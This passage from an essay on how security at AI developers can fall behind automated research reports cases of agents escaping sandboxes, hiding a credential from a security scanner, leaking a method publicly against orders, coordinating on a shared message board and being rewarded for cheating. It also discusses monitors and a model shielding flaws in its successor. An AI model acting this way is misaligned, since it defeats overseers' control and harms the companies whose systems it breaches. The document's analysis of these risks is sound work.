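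Still, missing precautions can't explain every case. OpenAI's agents found several flaws in Artifactory that its maker hadn't known about, so patching promptly would not have been enough. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so no barrier had failed, but the model still took unauthorized actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

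Alignment researchers stress that different models behave differently under the same restrictions. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and found that none of its eight production models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs. OpenAI found similar cheating in its own training. One agent that had to recreate a hidden program instead broke into where the program was stored and copied it. Training rewarded this, and such probing became more common as training went on.

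This is good evidence that training affects the risk, but not that developers can rely on training alone. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how far Mythos 5 would go. A model may also behave well in a simulation only because it recognizes that it is in one.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, like earlier technologies. They agree with the security practitioners that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they don't expect those methods to be enough for more capable agents. They would spend additional money on AI control, meaning restrictions and monitoring outside the model, before spending more on alignment. They also want standards for how AI companies are run, and they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

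I think the record fits their view best, mainly because of June 27. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, yet the run continued. Neither a stronger sandbox nor a better-behaved model would have corrected the decision to continue. OpenAI needed a rule to stop any run in which an agent attacks the company's own systems.

But control and alignment are harder to separate than their argument suggests. In May, a weak sandbox let agents succeed by methods OpenAI hadn't intended, and training rewarded some of those methods. By July, an OpenAI model was looking for gaps even after the company had fixed the ones it knew about. A security flaw in a training environment can therefore become a flaw in the model, and fixing it early should improve both control and alignment.

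### Agents at work on AI research

Most of these incidents happened in hacking tests, where developers had removed the usual safeguards and asked the model to attack something. They are a poor guide to how often a research agent would attack another company. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic had reviewed. That rate can't be applied to ordinary research either, because research agents have different tasks and much wider access.

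The underlying behavior also occurs outside hacking tests. Two of the agents that misused Artifactory in May were only trying to get files they needed, one for a spreadsheet task and the other from a protein database. Anthropic also tested its models on ordinary programming, data and operations tasks that gave them an incentive to leave their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs. Newer models tried less often, Opus 5 in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

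OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the case closest to automated research. A model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better way to lower the learning rate during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a public submission on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the learning-rate method.

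OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cited it. A research agent had leaked an algorithmic insight with no theft, bribery or sign of harmful aims. The insight was small, but an agent could leak a valuable one in the same way.

In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner and openly stated that purpose. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then restored it with a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the monitor missed only actions that the company judged minor, including failed attempts to log in to other employees' machines.

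Conflicting instructions, missing files and broken tools are common in research, so agents often won't be able to finish a task in the permitted way. This is more dangerous when agents work for longer, because they have more time to find a way around a restriction. In the ExploitGym runs, agents were more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work. Developers want agents that can work for days without help.

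Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI's agents are a less clear case, because METR found that many of them also wanted to help the other agents on OpenAI's message board, sometimes at the expense of their own tasks. METR's inquiry didn't cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Overstepping can also leave agents open to subversion. The agents on the board took assignments from strangers whose identity they couldn't check, and some began signing their messages only on the last day of the attack. An outsider who found the board could probably have given them orders too.

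## Why security can fall behind automated research

Security lag is the delay between a change that creates a risk and the protection against it. Automated research can lengthen this delay in three ways. Review lag occurs when agents change code and settings faster than anyone can check them. Construction lag occurs because some protections, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips, take years to make. Detection lag is the time before a developer notices that something has gone wrong.

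Money shortens some of these delays more than others. A developer can buy more monitoring within weeks, but nobody sells a finished data center that can keep out a determined state attacker.

### A queue for review

Suppose a developer's researchers make 1,000 security-relevant changes a week, such as new permissions or edits to the software that isolates training jobs, and its reviewers can check all 1,000. AI then doubles the number of changes to 2,000 a week, but review capacity grows by only 30%, to 1,300. The backlog grows by 700 changes a week and reaches 8,400 after twelve weeks. A change that joins the queue then waits about six and a half weeks for review.

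If *a* changes arrive each week and reviewers can check *c* of them, then after *t* weeks the backlog is (*a* − *c*)*t* changes, and a new change waits (*a*/*c* − 1)*t* weeks for review. The wait keeps growing as long as more changes arrive than reviewers can check.

| Growth in review capacity | Changes reviewed per week | Backlog after 12 weeks | Wait for a new change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,300 | 8,400 | 6.5 weeks |
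| 60% | 1,600 | 4,800 | 3 weeks |
| 90% | 1,900 | 1,200 | About 4 days |
| 100% | 2,000 | 0 | None |

No company would let such a queue grow forever. It could hold back every change until someone has reviewed it, but then only 1,300 changes a week would take effect, and its agents would give it 30% more changes instead of 100% more. Or it could keep research at full speed by letting changes take effect at once and reviewing them later, but after twelve weeks 8,400 unreviewed changes would be in use. If one change in a thousand contains a serious flaw, about eight of those changes would have one, and a new flaw would stay in use for six and a half weeks before a reviewer reached it.

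Reviewers could also keep up by spending 35% less time on each change, or they could concentrate on the riskiest ones. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends matching the depth of review to the risk, because requiring people to read every line limits agents to human reading speed. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 weekly changes contain 90% of the serious flaws. Reviewers could spend four times as long as usual on each of those and still check 500 of the rest. About 7% of the serious flaws would then go unreviewed, compared with 35% if reviewers picked 1,300 changes at random.

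This works only if the company can tell which changes are risky. The shared login that let OpenAI's agents leave each other messages probably looked like a minor convenience to whoever set it up.

### What happens to human review

The best evidence on review capacity comes from an ordinary software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of proposed code changes rose 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

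The company kept up mainly by using AI to review changes. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People still reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Human review also became less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

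A developer quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure: "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review." *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the vendor Faros AI on 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review time rose by 91%.

The thinner review did no obvious harm at the company that He and colleagues studied. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and a rough check of follow-up bug fixes found no problem. This is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly drop, but it is weak evidence about security. Engineers reverse a change when it breaks something, and a program with a missing permission check may work perfectly until someone exploits it.

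Security-related changes may also take up more of reviewers' time than other changes. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a study of changes that agents proposed on GitHub, security-related changes waited a median of 3.92 hours for review, compared with about seven minutes for the others. Part of the difference came from closer scrutiny and longer discussion. A four-hour wait is not serious in itself, but a company that plans its review capacity around the average change will underestimate how much it needs for security.

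### Protections that take years to build

Faster review would not help a company that needs a different building. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for the highest of RAND's five security levels, with input from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They started with the measures that take longest to prepare, because a company can't add them at short notice.

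The draft calls for a network with no connection to the outside world. The most sensitive models would be kept in separate enclaves inside it, where a physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from copying the weights out, even if other defenses failed. The rooms would have continuous shielding, double-doored entrances and no wireless devices, and at least two specially vetted people would have to be present at all times.

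AI chips would have to protect a model even from the computer that hosts them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement, because they rely on the host's processor to isolate their memory. New security features take years to develop, and an AI developer has to approach the chipmaker while the chipmaker is still planning the design.

Vetting people is slow too. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that many of the industry's technical staff aren't US citizens. The draft standard proposes five tiers of private vetting instead, but leaves open whether a company can reach the top level without government help.

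When AI research speeds up, models improve more in the time it takes to build a secure facility. Suppose construction takes two years. If the pace of AI progress doubles, as METR judged it had at Anthropic, models will advance as much in those two years as they previously would have in four. The facility may then open with protections that its planners chose for much weaker models.

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit effort behind the draft, wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft lists companies approaching fully automated AI research among the main users of this protection. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI, as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, automation would arrive at least a year before the protection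 meant for it. The task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also describes this order as likely unless developers change course. Both dates are uncertain, and the task force has an interest in making the problem seem urgent, but work on the facility would need to start early even if automation arrived a year later.

### How far developers are from levels 4 and 5

Developers don't publish their security levels, so outsiders estimate them. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving firmly into level 3, and that the most advanced perhaps had some level 4 measures. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3, also with some level 4 measures. For example, Anthropic uses a system that lets only approved programs run. It also limits how much data can leave its systems, but it enforces this limit through the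 network, whereas level 4 requires hardware enforcement.

These estimates are too rough to measure a year's progress, but they suggest developers advanced by less than one level. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety policy, the company names level 4 in its recommendations to the industry.

Level 5 is much further away. Nevo argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Building such facilities at full scale would cost tens of billions of dollars, and Nevo thought this unlikely without government support.

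### Anthropic's deadlines

Anthropic's public roadmap is the best available record of how long security projects take at an AI developer. The roadmap and *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its earlier versions, give these dates.

| Goal | First target | Outcome by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Done by April 2 |
| Plan an isolated research network (first phase) | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then largely done, with little work on physical controls |
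| Build a prototype of inference verification | September 30, 2026 | Done |
| Find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters as well as outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Done on October 6, 2026 |
| Keep central records of critical AI development and have AI search them | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Harden internal systems broadly | July 1, 2027 | Not yet due |

The isolated-network project was meant to explore how research would work under extreme security. The first phase required only a list of the components it would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On May 5, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic pushed the deadline back by four and a half months so it could move people to hardening its systems broadly, which it expected to improve safety more.

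This was probably a sensible choice, but it shows that security projects compete for the same staff. Less reassuringly, the company also cited doubts, after initial discussions, that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and measured how much working in them reduced productivity. It had listed the controls it needed and begun to put them into production, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on matching physical security because it prioritized other work. It added data center security to its broad hardening goal because it is building more of its own data centers.

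The software projects finished on time or early, while the project that needed new networks and physical controls slipped and remains partly unfinished. This fits the idea that construction lag is the hardest to shorten. But the sample is small and comes from one company, which set its own targets and judged its own results.

Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time AI research could be fully automated. But the broad hardening isn't due until July 2027, and the company thinks full automation is plausible months earlier.

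### Failures that go unnoticed

A developer can respond only to failures it knows about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the company's July outage had not understood the warnings from May.

OpenAI's earlier monitoring also did not cover every training run or other use in which a model had tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company says it had focused its monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work.

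The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

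OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If that ratio holds, monitoring can grow with research without a matching increase in staff, as long as the company keeps paying for it. But someone still has to understand the alerts, as the decision to continue the June 27 run showed.

Security gaps can also last a long time at other companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, some of Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

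The same delay in finding a flaw does more damage when research moves faster. Suppose a flaw in a shared training library goes unnoticed for eight weeks. At 1,000 changes a week, up to 8,000 later changes might depend on the flawed code. At 2,000 a week, up to 16,000 might, and the developer would have to check twice as many changes.

### Why developers accept the lag

Security is easy to postpone because a company can count the experiments that a new restriction delayed this week, but not the thefts it prevented. The measures that managers watch can have the same bias. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official target was the number of merged changes, which reflected the extra output but not the loss of human review.

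A theft may go undetected. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in a future war. The developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime, and the public would bear much of the eventual harm. Even a company that correctly weighed its own losses would therefore spend less on security than is best for society.

Competition adds to this pressure, because a developer that invests heavily in security may fall behind rivals that don't. Fist and colleagues warn that the pressure could grow as competitors automate more of their research. In a sign of haste, some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

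*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for public funding for protections that no single company could justify commercially. It draws on interviews and a workshop with specialists from industry, government and civil society. Some of the writers disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, but this doesn't affect whether the economic argument is sound.

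Companies can be cautious even when they face competition. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company acknowledged great cost and delays to its research, but it accepted them only after a public failure had made the danger visible.

### Attackers are getting faster

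Delays matter more when attackers need less time. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours by mid-2026. These figures don't show how often attackers succeed, and a working exploit is only one step in a break-in, but a company can no longer count on having months to fix a known flaw.

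If security fixes joined the queue in the earlier example, each would wait more than a hundred times as long as attackers now need. Letting urgent fixes skip the queue would help, but staff would still have to test them and install them on every affected machine. Nevo expects AI to help attackers sooner than defenders because attackers can use a new tool at once, while defenders often need evaluations and approvals first. Security teams can use AI too, but writing a fix in minutes won't help much if approval takes a week.

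Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. If that rate held through a two-year construction project, these abilities would double almost five times, roughly a 28-fold increase on whatever scale the tests use. A developer that left its security unchanged could then drop a level on RAND's scale, because ordinary criminals would have abilities that only experts had before.

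### When security can keep up

A developer can sometimes put protection in place before it is needed. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and began to require monitoring whenever the model used tools. As in the queue example, OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. It moved safety research to the new environments first, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting on August 18. This protected OpenAI against a model it was still developing, though many of the measures addressed failures that an earlier model had exposed.

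Defenders can also get a head start on outside attackers. Fist and colleagues point to programs that give selected defenders early access to a new model, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same abilities.

Faster research also doesn't necessarily bring more risky changes, because many of the extra changes may be experiments that don't touch the company's main systems. The draft standard for level 5 lets agents run research code that people haven't fully reviewed, as long as it runs in confined environments away from the enclaves that hold the weights. Code with direct access to the weights would still need testing and approval. In the queue example, if 700 of the 2,000 weekly changes could run safely this way, reviewers could handle the other 1,300 without a backlog.

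Counts of AI-written code can exaggerate the problem. *Beyond Code Generation* describes one dataset in which only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in the saved version of the project. Fist and colleagues also note that if better models become harder to find, full automation might only sustain the current pace of progress. Developers would then have more time to build protections, though they might still have to review far more changes.

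Confinement seems the most useful of these answers because it reduces the amount of work that needs review, not just the time each review takes. But it depends on isolation that works, which OpenAI's sandboxes lacked. Any change to the isolation software, or to a service that confined agents can reach, must therefore still wait for human review, even when the queue is long.

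## How far AI can speed up security work itself

In the queue example, a backlog formed because AI doubled the number of changes but raised review capacity by only 30%. That gap may not last, because the models that write training code can also review it. Whatever speeds up research should therefore speed up security too, and security may keep pace without special effort. OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security work", including defense against other models, and thinks this will let its safeguards grow with its models' abilities. Willison (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who calls the need for such defenses the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

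AI could speed up security work even more than it speeds up AI research, because security findings are often quicker to test. A researcher with a new training method may wait days for chips to test it, while an agent that suspects a flaw in a program can often confirm it by making the program crash. The evidence for a speedup is strongest for work of this kind, where a machine can check the result.

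### Sorting alerts

Monitoring tools at a large company raise more alerts than its staff can investigate, and many are false alarms. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI now sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person gets involved. OpenAI is connecting more of these alerts to limited automatic responses, but people still make the decisions with the largest consequences.

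Brockman's figure measures how much of the sorting AI does. It doesn't measure how many real attacks the AI dismissed or how much time the staff saved. By its own count, the security vendor Rapid7 cut the time its staff spent chasing false alarms by 25% after it began using models such as GPT-5.5 for the first sorting. That makes this part of the job about 1.3 times as fast.

### Finding flaws

Anthropic has compared human and automated red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Between April 20 and September 11, 2026, it offered bounties to outsiders who could get past its filters against biological weapons. It then gave an automated system the same eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours,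 while the bounties took weeks to months.

This is strong evidence about one task. The 24 results overlap because they share eight questions. The outsiders probably didn't work on the bounties full time, which would make the difference in hours of work smaller than the difference in dates. The comparison covers only filters on what Claude tells its users, not the accounts, networks and buildings that protect the weights, and it ends once the system has found a weakness.

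Another Anthropic test shows that AI still has trouble finding logic bugs when it isn't told what rule the code should follow. A logic bug makes a program break a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes the test, which used 21 known logic bugs. Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the unpatched code and submitted inputs, and a bug counted as found if an input made the patched and unpatched versions behave differently. The model found 11 bugs with only the code, and 20 when the researchers also gave it the rule.

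Knowing the rule nearly doubled the score. Engineers at an AI developer may know many such unwritten rules, like which service may reach the internet and why. Agents cannot check these rules reliably until someone writes them down.

Newer models are better at guessing the rules. Given only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of the improvement may come from memory, because the newest models recalled most of the bugs that had become public by the end of 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

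### Fixing what AI finds

Anthropic has also used Claude to search open-source software for unknown flaws, but here the steps after the search have been much slower. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
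| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that were patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. The comparison is rough because the November counts cover more Claude models and, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, exclude duplicates the company identified later.

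Anthropic says human review limits how fast the work can go. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they may have received the most promising ones. Claude Mythos Preview also misjudges how serious its findings are. It had rated eight of 27 published flaws critical, and only one kept that rating. In one case, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential, a requirement the model couldn't easily have learned from the source code.

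A company can fix its own software without waiting for volunteers. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* cites the finance company Ramp, which fixed about 100 issues in six days by having agents write the patches and people review them. Brockman had ChatGPT examine his personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. But he owned the whole site and could approve every change himself. At a larger organization, fixes are often delayed until someone works out who is responsible for them, which the playbook lists as a common bottleneck. Even in OpenAI's proposed system, a person reviews each fix and someone with authority deploys it.

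### Machine-checked proofs

A test shows that a program works on the inputs someone tried, while a formal proof can cover every input of a given kind. A proof requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. Experts used to need years to write such proofs for real software.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that the compiled code would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test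 Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V chip.

According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. It also found and repaired bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

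The project shows that AI can do this work at a scale people never managed, but it proved only a narrow property. A login program that admitted everyone without a password could still pass, because it would never crash. The proofs also don't cover multithreaded programs, and they wouldn't have stopped the LiteLLM attacker, who used valid tokens.

Google DeepMind proved more about a smaller piece of software. Its agents showed that the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches a specification of what the code should do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check.

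A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so the specification has to be right. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark, though the benchmark's own test accepted only 81.3%. Real software is harder to specify. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. The software that a verified program runs on can also have bugs. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof.

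### What a tenfold gain adds up to

Suppose a security project takes 50 weeks. Thirty of those weeks are spent on tasks that AI does ten times faster, such as finding flaws, writing patches, reading logs and proving properties of code. The other 20 are spent on tasks that AI barely speeds up, such as construction, waiting for new hardware, vetting people and getting teams to agree. With AI, the first part takes three weeks and the second still takes about 20. The project therefore takes about 23 weeks instead of 50, which is about 2.2 times faster.

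If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole gets done 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Better models soon stop helping unless they also shorten the slow part. If the two parts of the project run at the same time, the gain is even smaller. The project would have taken 30 weeks before AI and would now take 20, because the slow part takes that long.

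Getting teams to agree on security decisions is slow, which is easy to overlook. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI went through its paused research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Agents can prepare such decisions, but the people who lose access or time still have to accept them.

A factor of 2.2 might still be enough, because research has bottlenecks too. If half of research is work that AI does ten times faster and the other half is waiting for experiments, research runs 1.8 times faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, which is in the same range. On these numbers, the security project would keep up even though 40% of it didn't speed up.

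This comparison makes security's position look better than it is. Review work grows with the number of changes, and Anthropic's code per engineer has grown far more than its pace of progress. An average can also hide a weak point, and Anthropic's roadmap describes security as fundamentally a matter of the weakest link. A research group that speeds up coding but not data collection still gets better models, whereas if a developer speeds up patching but not vetting, an attacker can recruit an employee instead of looking for an unpatched machine.

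### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers can use AI too, so a developer could speed up its defenses and still fall behind. Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that the balance has long favored attackers and that AI threatens to tip it completely, though they call their forecasts speculation. Anthropic's security researchers expect defenders to gain more in the end, as they did from fuzzing, but think attackers could benefit more at first. Brockman believes AI may shift the economics in defenders' favor, but warns that open-weight models with hacking abilities are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

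Recent results make the short-term worry look reasonable. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and the model turned them into working exploits in 181 of 250 trials. The earlier Opus 4.6 produced two. Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and other protections, so a real attack would be harder. But the company also turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into full control of a machine in under a day, for less than $2,000 in computing. Maintainers, by contrast, had patched only an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

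Defenders, unlike attackers, can remove exposed code. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Claude examined 25 projects for code that strangers could reach unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, a program for remote access, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. The next version put about 20% of the program's code out of strangers' reach, which protects against every unknown flaw in that code.

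Flaws may also become scarce in code that changes slowly. Other AI tools had helped the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, remove two or three hundred bugs before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, and the project accepted only one, which was minor, according to etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*.

An AI developer's own code is harder to clear of security flaws because it changes quickly. Suppose the developer's engineers and agents add 100 flaws a month, and each stays in live code for two months. Live code then contains about 200 flaws at any time. If agents multiply the amount of new code by five and its quality stays the same, the developer has to cut the average life of a flaw from two months to 12 days to keep the number at 200.

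Leading developers are better placed than most defenders because they can search their own code with models that nobody outside the company has. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony on behalf of an industry-backed group, Meserole (2026) expects small operators with weak defenses to face the greatest danger. But big developers depend on smaller suppliers, and the LiteLLM and Mercor breaches show how an attacker can use one supplier to reach many other companies. A developer also lacks this advantage against its own agents, which may run on the same model as its defenses.

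### A model that guards its successor

A developer that relies on AI for security will often have each model check the code, data and records that go into the next one. If one model has a hidden flaw, it may approve work that passes the flaw on, and each successor may be just as unable to notice it.

Extra reviewers help less when they miss the same flaws. Suppose a model misses 10% of serious flaws. Two reviewers with that miss rate would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. But if half of the missed flaws are ones that no copy of the model can detect, two copies would miss about 5.3%, and a hundred would still miss 5%. If the model is deliberately protecting a flaw, more copies might not help.

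The developer can avoid part of this problem with checks that don't depend on trusting the model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that nonsense in a model's proof does no harm, because a small, verified checker will reject it. A patch can be partly checked in a similar way, by rerunning the original attack to see whether it still works. But an untrustworthy model could write a specification that omits the important property, or a patch that stops one attack and enables another. People therefore need to focus on the specifications and on what the tests leave out.

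Cryptography offers another way to check which model is running. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves which model produced a given reply, so an outsider needn't trust the company that ran it. Generating the proof takes about 72 times as much computing as generating the reply, and checking it takes about 17 seconds. Proving one in a thousand replies, chosen at random, would increase a developer's computing by roughly 7%. Like Anthropic's inference verification, this could expose a substituted model but not a flaw in the approved one.

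Alert sorting and searches of development records have no comparable check. When a model wrongly dismisses an alert, the developer sees the same thing it would see if nothing had happened. It needs people, or a model with a different origin, to examine a random sample of what the first model dismissed. Otherwise the developer could automate most of its security work with little idea of how well it was being done.

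### When security can keep up by itself

The objection is most convincing for software that the developer owns, when a machine can check the results and the developer can install fixes quickly. If the developer's models are at least as good as the attackers', security work on that software could speed up at least as much as research. For buildings, chips and vetting, the objection holds only if the developer started early enough or can manage without them. It is weakest where the developer has to rely on the judgment of the model it is guarding against.

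Even in the best case, security won't keep up without special effort. Agents do security work only when someone assigns them to it, and the chips they use can't be used for research at the same time. In its playbook, OpenAI advises leaders to pause lower-priority projects, set aside staff and money, and put a named executive in charge.

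## Rules for deciding how much to spend on security

A developer could use several rules to decide how many people, agents and chips to assign to security. Proportional security is any rule under which security spending rises as AI does more of the research.

A hypothetical developer spends 5% of its $700 million annual research budget, or $35 million, on security. Over seven months, its research budget stays the same, but the share of research tasks its agents finish without help rises from a quarter to half. OpenAI reported a similar rise between March and October 2026.

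Under a fixed-share rule, the developer keeps spending 5% of its research budget on security, which is still $35 million. The rule is simple and doesn't require measuring automation. If the extra agents increase the research budget, security gets 5% of the increase.

Under a rising-share rule, the percentage goes up with automation. If it doubles along with AI's share of the work, security gets 10%, or $70 million. The developer could also raise it by less. If $15 million of its security spending protects things that agents don't affect, it might double only the other $20 million and spend $55 million in all. The amount also depends on how the developer measures AI's share, because code per engineer, unaided tasks and the pace of progress have risen at very different rates.

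Under a break-even rule, the developer keeps increasing security spending until another dollar would reduce expected loss by only a dollar. The amount depends on how automation changes the chance and the cost of a breach.

A threshold rule specifies protections instead of a sum. Suppose the developer decides that once agents do 40% of its research, it needs protections that cost $90 million a year. It spends $35 million a year until it reaches that threshold and $90 million afterward. If the threshold were 60%, the doubling would not change its spending.

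A gate rule holds research back until the protections are ready. The developer still pays $90 million, but if half of its research has to wait two months, it also delays about $58 million worth of research.

| Rule | Security spending after AI's share doubles | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | $35 million | None |
| Rising share | $70 million, or less with a gentler slope | None |
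| Break-even | About $40 million to $79 million in the cases below | None |
| Threshold | $90 million if the developer has crossed the line, otherwise $35 million | May continue before the protections are ready |
| Gate | $90 million | Half of it waits two months |

### The Gordon and Loeb model

The standard version of the break-even rule comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who published it in 2002. Suppose a company will suffer a breach with probability *v* if it spends nothing more on security, and the breach would cost it *L*. Its expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the probability, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. In the simplest form of one formula they used, the probability falls to *v*/(α*z* + 1), where a higher α means the same spending gives more protection. If α is 0.1 per million dollars, the first $10 million cuts the probability to half of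 *v*, the next $10 million to a third, and the next to a quarter.

The company wants to minimize its expected loss plus its spending, which is *vL*/(α*z* + 1) + *z*. One more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by α*vL*/(α*z* + 1)². Setting this equal to one dollar and solving for *z* gives the best amount to spend:

*z* = (√(α*vL*) − 1)/α

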